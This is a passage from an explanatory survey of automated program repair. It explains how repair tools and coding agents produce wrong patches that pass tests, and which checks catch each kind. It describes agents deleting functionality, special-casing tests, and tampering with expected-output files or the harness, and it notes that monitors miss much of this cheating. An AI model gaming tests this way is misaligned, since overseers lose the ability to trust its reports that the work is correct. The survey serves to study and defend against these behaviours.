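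Deletion still occurs, but it is classified under other names. One of the 11 patches that broke something concerned points in SymPy. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point wrongly caused an error about imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check, but CodeStory's patch skips it whenever evaluation is off, so SymPy then accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates. The libtiff patches made the same mistake by removing a faulty safety check instead of repairing it, although in SymPy the check still runs when evaluation is on, which is the default.

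Still, the typical error seems to have changed. Nearly all of GenProg's plausible patches removed something. In the sample of 77, 13 patches differed from the developers' fix because they added code for extra situations, and only 4 because they left out a change that the developers had made. In 16 others, the patch and the developers' fix had no change in common, which may mean that the agent had understood the issue differently. These counts, and the 82 logic errors and incomplete fixes among the 100 patches from 2026, suggest that partial fixes and fixes based on a misreading of the issue now outnumber plain deletions on this benchmark. The evidence is indirect, because nobody has checked these patches for the older forms.

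The older forms may be more common where the test is weaker. The kernel benchmark tests whether a program that used to crash the kernel still does. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* reports recurring shallow fixes that stop the crash but leave other data or error handling in a wrong state. GenProg's patches for crashes in PHP and lighttpd passed in much the same way.

### Comparing the studies

| Study | Tools | Sample | Result | Forms reported |
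|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GenProg | 110 plausible patches for 18 bugs | No correct patch for 16 bugs | 104 patches equivalent to deletions |
| Ginelli and colleagues | jKali | Patches for 52 failed builds | 50 wrong | All deletions, by design |
| Xuan and colleagues | Nopol | Patches for 17 bugs | 4 wrong | Wrong conditions |
| Martinez and colleagues | jGenProg, jKali, Nopol | 84 patches for 47 bugs | 61 wrong, 12 unknown | Deletion and fitting to test data, not counted |
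| Le and colleagues | Eight tools | 189 patches | 152 wrong by majority | None |
| Smith and colleagues | GenProg, RSRepair | Patches for student programs | Median patch passed 75% of held-out tests | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Three agents | 77 of 260 patches that differed from the developers' fix | 22 wrong, 51 uncertain | 11 regressions, 6 partial fixes, 5 others |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 30 agents | 11,041 accepted patches, 100 of them sorted by hand | 2,184 rejected by new tests | Of the 100: 47 logic errors, 35 incomplete fixes, 18 others |

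The results in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the tools. The 22 wrong patches out of 77 come from a group that Wang and colleagues had already found suspicious, while the 61 out of 84 come from all the patches that three tools produced. Tests produced the 2,184 rejections, and people checked only a small part of them. Some rows also overlap. Le and colleagues reused patches from the Java study, and 95 of their 189 came from Nopol alone, so their high share of wrong patches is not independent confirmation.

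Even for the same tool, results can differ widely between studies. Xuan and colleagues, who developed Nopol, found that it was wrong on 4 of 17 bugs. Martinez and colleagues later found that 25 of its 35 patches were wrong. Xuan's team had written extra tests for some of their bugs, while Martinez's team left the test suites unchanged.

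## Which checks catch which form

Reading patches one at a time is slow, so researchers have developed checks that a repair tool can run before anyone sees a patch. Wu and colleagues ask which claims about a program's behaviour each kind of test can support, and the answer depends on the form of wrong patch. In the upload function, for example, several checks catch the deleted limit but miss the exception for n = 50.

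### Stronger tests

Le Goues and colleagues report in their slides that adding one test for nullhttpd and more tests for the sorting program led to better repairs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours eventually produced "debugged, improved programs" in all its GenProg cases.

Qi and colleagues had much less success with GenProg's larger set of bugs. They corrected the test scripts for PHP, libtiff and gmp, and added tests that the known wrong patches failed. They then reran GenProg for every combination of bug and random seed that had produced a wrong patch. It found 13 new patches, all wrong, for one bug in libtiff and one in lighttpd. After the researchers added two more tests, GenProg found no patches.

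Both accounts can be true, because rejecting a wrong patch does not produce a correct one. If the upload function gets a third test, which requires it to reject a 500-megabyte file, the deletion fails. But GenProg can only delete, copy and move whole statements. The function's only condition, `n > 10`, is true for both 50 and 500, so rearranging the function's own statements cannot make it treat the two files differently. Unless a suitable statement exists elsewhere in the program, GenProg cannot produce a patch that passes all three tests.

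If a tool's search space contains a correct patch, tests with correct expected results never reject it, and rejecting wrong patches makes the tool more likely to return it. If the space contains no correct patch, better tests can only reduce the number of wrong patches that pass, perhaps to zero. Le Goues and colleagues' slides express a similar idea as a formula, in which the quality of a repair is the lower of the technique's quality and the test suite's quality.

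Qi and colleagues suggest that the reruns may have found nothing because GenProg's search space contains no correct patches for these bugs, or because its search is too close to random to find them. The reruns cannot show which, since they repeated the original seeds and did not try every possible edit. Other tools' results on the same 105 bugs suggest that both the search space and the search order matter. SPR's search space contains more correct patches, and Prophet, which learned from past human patches which candidates to try first, found correct patches for 14 bugs.

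For most users, no patch is better than a wrong one, although a programmer then loses the clue that a wrong deletion can give.

Stronger tests can also reject good patches. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that the tests developers submit with a change can be too strict, because they check for that particular change rather than whether the task is solved. For example, if the upload function's developers had also changed its answer from "reject" to "too large" and tested for the new wording, a patch that only corrected the limit would fail.

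### Tests generated from the old program

A tool can generate test inputs automatically, but each test also needs the right answer for its input. EvoSuite, a test generator for Java, gets these answers by running the existing program and recording what it does. This works well when the program is already correct, but during a repair the program still contains the bug, so some of the recorded answers are wrong.

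| Generated input | Recorded answer | Right answer | Deletion | Exception for n = 50 | Correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 500 | reject | reject | fails | passes | passes |
| n = 60 | reject | accept | fails | passes | fails |

The test at 500 megabytes exposes the deleted limit. The test at 60 megabytes requires the buggy behavior, so it rejects the correct patch and accepts the exception.

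It helps to separate regressions from incomplete fixes, as Yu and colleagues do, because the old program gives the right output for inputs that a regression breaks but the wrong output for inputs that an incomplete fix leaves broken.

Yu and colleagues tried to remove the misleading tests with a method called UnsatGuided, which they combined with Nopol:

1. Nopol finds a patch that passes the developers' own tests.
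2. EvoSuite generates tests for the files that the patch changes.
3. UnsatGuided adds one generated test and runs Nopol again, allowing twice the time that the original patch took.
4. If Nopol finds a patch, the test stays. If not, UnsatGuided drops the test. It then repeats step 3 with the next one.

UnsatGuided drops generated tests that contradict the developers' tests. Suppose a tool can repair the upload function only with a condition of the form `n > k`. If a generated test requires rejection at 30 megabytes and the developers' test requires acceptance at 50, no value of k satisfies both, so UnsatGuided drops the generated test. But a generated test that requires rejection at 60 contradicts neither of the developers' tests. UnsatGuided keeps it, and k must now be between 50 and 59, which rules out the correct limit of 100.

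Yu and colleagues tried this on 224 bugs from Defects4J, usually running EvoSuite with 30 random seeds per bug. Nopol on its own found patches for 42 bugs, of which only two were correct. To measure what was wrong with the others, the team corrected the recorded answers using the developers' fixed versions, which would not exist for a new bug. The corrected tests found regressions in 19 patches and incomplete fixes in 13; six patches had both.

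UnsatGuided reduced the regressions in 16 of the 19 patches and removed them completely in six, but it made regressions worse for two other bugs. It had little effect on the 13 incomplete fixes, improving two, worsening two and leaving nine unchanged. Both correct patches stayed correct.

The researchers also inspected a sample of the new patches by hand and found one bug whose patch had changed from wrong to correct. An earlier version of Nopol had produced the condition `-1 == b` for this bug. With the generated tests, Nopol instead produced a condition requiring the product of the two values to be nonzero, which has the same effect as the developers' fix.

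No generated test exposed the remaining 14 wrong patches, which the researchers identified by reading them. But generated tests did reveal faults in three Nopol patches that the manual study of 84 Java patches had counted as correct. The method took an hour or less on average for 28 of the 42 bugs, but about 24 hours for one.

*Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (Ghanbari, 2019) describes DiffTGen, which looks for inputs on which the buggy and patched programs behave differently and then asks a person which behaviour is right. For the deletion, it might show that the function used to reject a 500-megabyte file and now accepts it. The exception changes the answer only at n = 50, where the new answer is right, so DiffTGen would have no wrong change to show. Ghanbari accordingly expects methods that generate regression tests to miss partial fixes.

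Testers can check properties that should hold across many inputs. For example, if the upload function accepts a file, it should also accept any smaller one. A patch that adds an exception for 50 megabytes violates this property because it still rejects 49. Testers can catch this without knowing that the correct limit is 100. However, the property doesn't catch a patch that deletes the size check or one that uses the narrow rule `n > 50`.

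*AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) describes a system that generates property-based tests for coding agents' patches. On SWE-bench Verified patches from the agent SpecRover, the tests rejected 105 of 245 wrong patches, or 43%. Some of the tests were wrong and rejected correct patches.

### Forbidden edits

Another approach is to exclude suspicious edits from the search. In *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair*, Tan, Yoshida and colleagues (2016) read the patches that GenProg and SPR produced for GenProg's benchmark. They found 14 features that recurred in the wrong patches and rarely appeared in correct ones. Deleting an `if` statement was the most common feature in GenProg's wrong patches (28%), and inserting a condition that is never true was the most common in SPR's (39%). They condensed the 14 features into seven forbidden edits, called anti-patterns.

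| Forbidden edit | Example of a patch it blocks |
|---|---|
| Delete a `return`, an `exit`, an assertion or a call to an error function | A libtiff tool reports that a file has the wrong format but no longer stops |
| Delete an `if`, a `switch` or a loop | PHP no longer handles the result of a call to the user's own code |
| Delete the only statement in a block | A libtiff tool no longer sets the value that signals failure |
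| Delete an assignment to a variable that a later `if` tests | libtiff no longer stores the result that decides whether to report an error |
| Delete the update of a loop's counter | A loop that should count up never changes its counter |
| Insert a `return`, `exit` or `goto` anywhere except at the end of a block | PHP returns before it can report an invalid position in a string |
| Insert a condition that is always true or always false | lighttpd never runs the code inside a branch |

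These rules block every version of the deletion in the upload function. The line `answer = "reject"` is the only statement in its block, so a tool may not delete it. The tool also may not replace `n > 10` with `false` or insert an early `return answer`.

The rules do not block the exception `n > 10 and n != 50`, because that condition is true for some files and false for others. They would block an exception written as `if n == 50: return "accept"`, but only because it inserts an early return.

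Tan and colleagues added the rules to SPR and AE. They ran both tools with and without the rules on 86 bugs, 49 of them from a benchmark they had not used to derive the rules.

| Result | AE without rules | AE with rules | SPR without rules | SPR with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a correct patch | 3 | 2 | 12 | 13 |
| Bugs with only wrong patches | 73 | 70 | 59 | 57 |

The rules barely changed the number of bugs with a correct patch. They usually led to the same patch or to a different wrong one, though the new patch removed less code for 19 bugs with AE and 10 with SPR. They also cut the number of candidate patches by an average of 40% for AE and 28% for SPR, which made the search faster. On the 49 bugs from the other benchmark, SPR's total number of patches fell from 87 to 54, and all 33 of the patches it no longer produced were wrong. That saves a programmer some reading. (The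 AE runs used the old, weak test scripts for libtiff and PHP, while the SPR runs used corrected ones.)

A simple ban on deleting statements worked less well than the full set of seven rules. For five bugs, the version with the ban removed more functionality, in some cases by inserting an early return that skipped many lines.

The rules can also block a correct fix. The PHP developers fixed one bug by deleting an obsolete `if` statement. AE finds this fix when run without the rules, but the rules forbid the deletion, so with them it produces a wrong patch that passes the tests. Similarly, if the owners of the upload function decided to remove the size limit, deleting `answer = "reject"` would be the right change, even though the same edit is wrong while the function is meant to enforce the limit.

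Later results with Java tools show a similar trade-off. Ghanbari applied the seven rules to patches from three tools on 395 bugs. In one configuration of PraPR, the number of correct patches ranked first rose by 27.8%, but the rules discarded up to 9.3% of PraPR's correct patches overall. The rules did not help the other two tools, and discarded three correct patches from SimFix and one from CapGen. *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools* reports that, on 14 bugs, such rules reduced the number of test-passing patches from a Java version of GenProg from 67 to 29, counting patches whether or not they were correct.

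Ghanbari also points out that no program can decide in every case whether a condition is always true, so a tool can only approximate some of the rules.

### Output comparison and isolation

Comparing the program's full output with the right answer catches most patches that suppress output, including the empty sorted list and the `uniq` patch, but not the `look` patch. It also misses the deleted limit and the exception in the upload function.

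Some tests have no correct output to compare against and check only whether an operating-system kernel still crashes. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) reports a manual check of 31 patches that prevented a crash, all written with the language model GPT-4o. Ten appeared to be correct, seven changed the right functions without properly fixing the cause, and 14 were wrong.

Even a strict comparison is useless if the patched program can interfere with it. Several kinds of separation help:

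- *Fresh test files.* Restoring the tests and expected outputs before each candidate stops one patch from raising the scores of later ones. But a program can still delete the restored file during its own run and pass. To prevent this, the harness can keep the expected output out of the program's reach until the program has finished.
- *Read-only expected outputs.* These stop a program from overwriting the right answers. On Unix systems, though, permission to delete a file depends on the folder that contains it, so the folder needs protection too.
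- *A separate interpreter.* An undamaged copy of PHP can run the test script while the patched copy runs only the test program.
- *A separate process that receives plain data.* If the harness compares text or numbers instead of objects supplied by the program, an object that counts as equal to everything no longer helps. Ending the program also doesn't end the test run.

The harness should also count anything other than an explicit pass as a failure, including a crash or a missing file. GenProg's developers describe a related "sanity check" in their slides, which confirms before a search begins that the buggy program compiles, passes the tests it should pass and fails the ones that expose the bug. This caught many of their early problems in reproducing bugs. Repeating the check during the search would probably have exposed the deleted expected-output file, because the original buggy program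 would have started passing the tests it should fail.

Isolation protects the tests from tampering but does not make them stricter. In *ImpossibleBench*, for example, code that special-cased the tests still passed when the tests were read-only.

### Review by people and language models

A reviewer who knows what the upload function is for can reject both the deletion and the exception without running any tests. The exception `n != 50` looks odd even to someone who doesn't know the limit. The narrow rule `n > 50` looks reasonable unless the reviewer knows the limit should be 100. Reviewers also disagree about less obvious patches, so one approval is not conclusive.

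METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked open-source maintainers whether they would accept agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in such decisions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

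Maintainers can reject a working patch for reasons such as poor style, so this result does not mean that half the patches were wrong. Unlike human contributors, the agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, also had no chance to revise their work in response to comments.

Language models can review far more patches than people can, but they accept some wrong patches and reject some correct ones. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a model that judged patches against a written list of requirements. It rejected 219 (43.5%) of the 504 patches that had passed tests reproducing the bug. The most useful rejections were of patches that stopped the failure without fixing its cause, which a test for the failure alone would miss. Some rejections were mistakes, including five based partly on compilation errors, although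 all five patches had compiled and passed the tests.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examines judgements of code more generally. All the judge models underestimated how often human-written code was correct. In 19% of the cases where a model wrongly rejected correct code, it had misinterpreted a statement in the code. Other mistakes arose because the model lacked access to code defined elsewhere, or because it rejected the code for reasons other than correctness.

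The monitors in *ImpossibleBench* missed much of the cheating on the larger software projects. GPT-5 was much better at detecting cheating in the short programs in *EvilGenie*, where a special case is easier to notice.

Studies of AI reviewers may also depend on AI judgements. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examines how such reviewers handle wrong patches that pass the tests. Language-model agents applied the labelling rules to the 90 patches, and the three authors each checked 30. In one part of the study, language models also classified the reviews, and nobody checked those classifications. Claude Opus 5.5 did some of this work and was also one of the models tested. The paper discloses all this, but the reviewers and those measuring them could still share the same errors.

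### Remedies for each form

| Remedy | Functionality deletion | Special-casing | Empty or suppressed output | Altered harness or expected-output files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More hand-written tests | Catch it if they use the removed feature | Catch it if they cover other affected inputs | Catch it if they check the output | Miss it if they run in the same damaged harness |
| Tests generated from the old program | Catch it where the old behaviour was right | Mostly miss it, and may require the bug | Catch it where the old output was right and not empty | Miss it if they run in the same damaged harness |
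| Forbidden edits | Block many deletions, including some correct ones | Block inserted early returns but not ordinary conditions | Block many early exits and deleted error reports | Miss it, because no rule covers access to files or processes |
| Full output comparison | Misses it if the tested outputs are right | Misses it, because the tested outputs are right | Catches it unless the right output is also empty | Works only if the comparison and the right answers are intact |
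| Isolation | Does not help | Does not help, except by hiding the tests from an agent | Stops an early exit from ending the test run | Protects the files and processes that it separates from the program |
| Review | Catches it if the reviewer knows what the code was for | Catches literal matches more easily than narrow rules | Catches visible early exits and swallowed errors | Catches changed tests if the reviewer sees those changes too |
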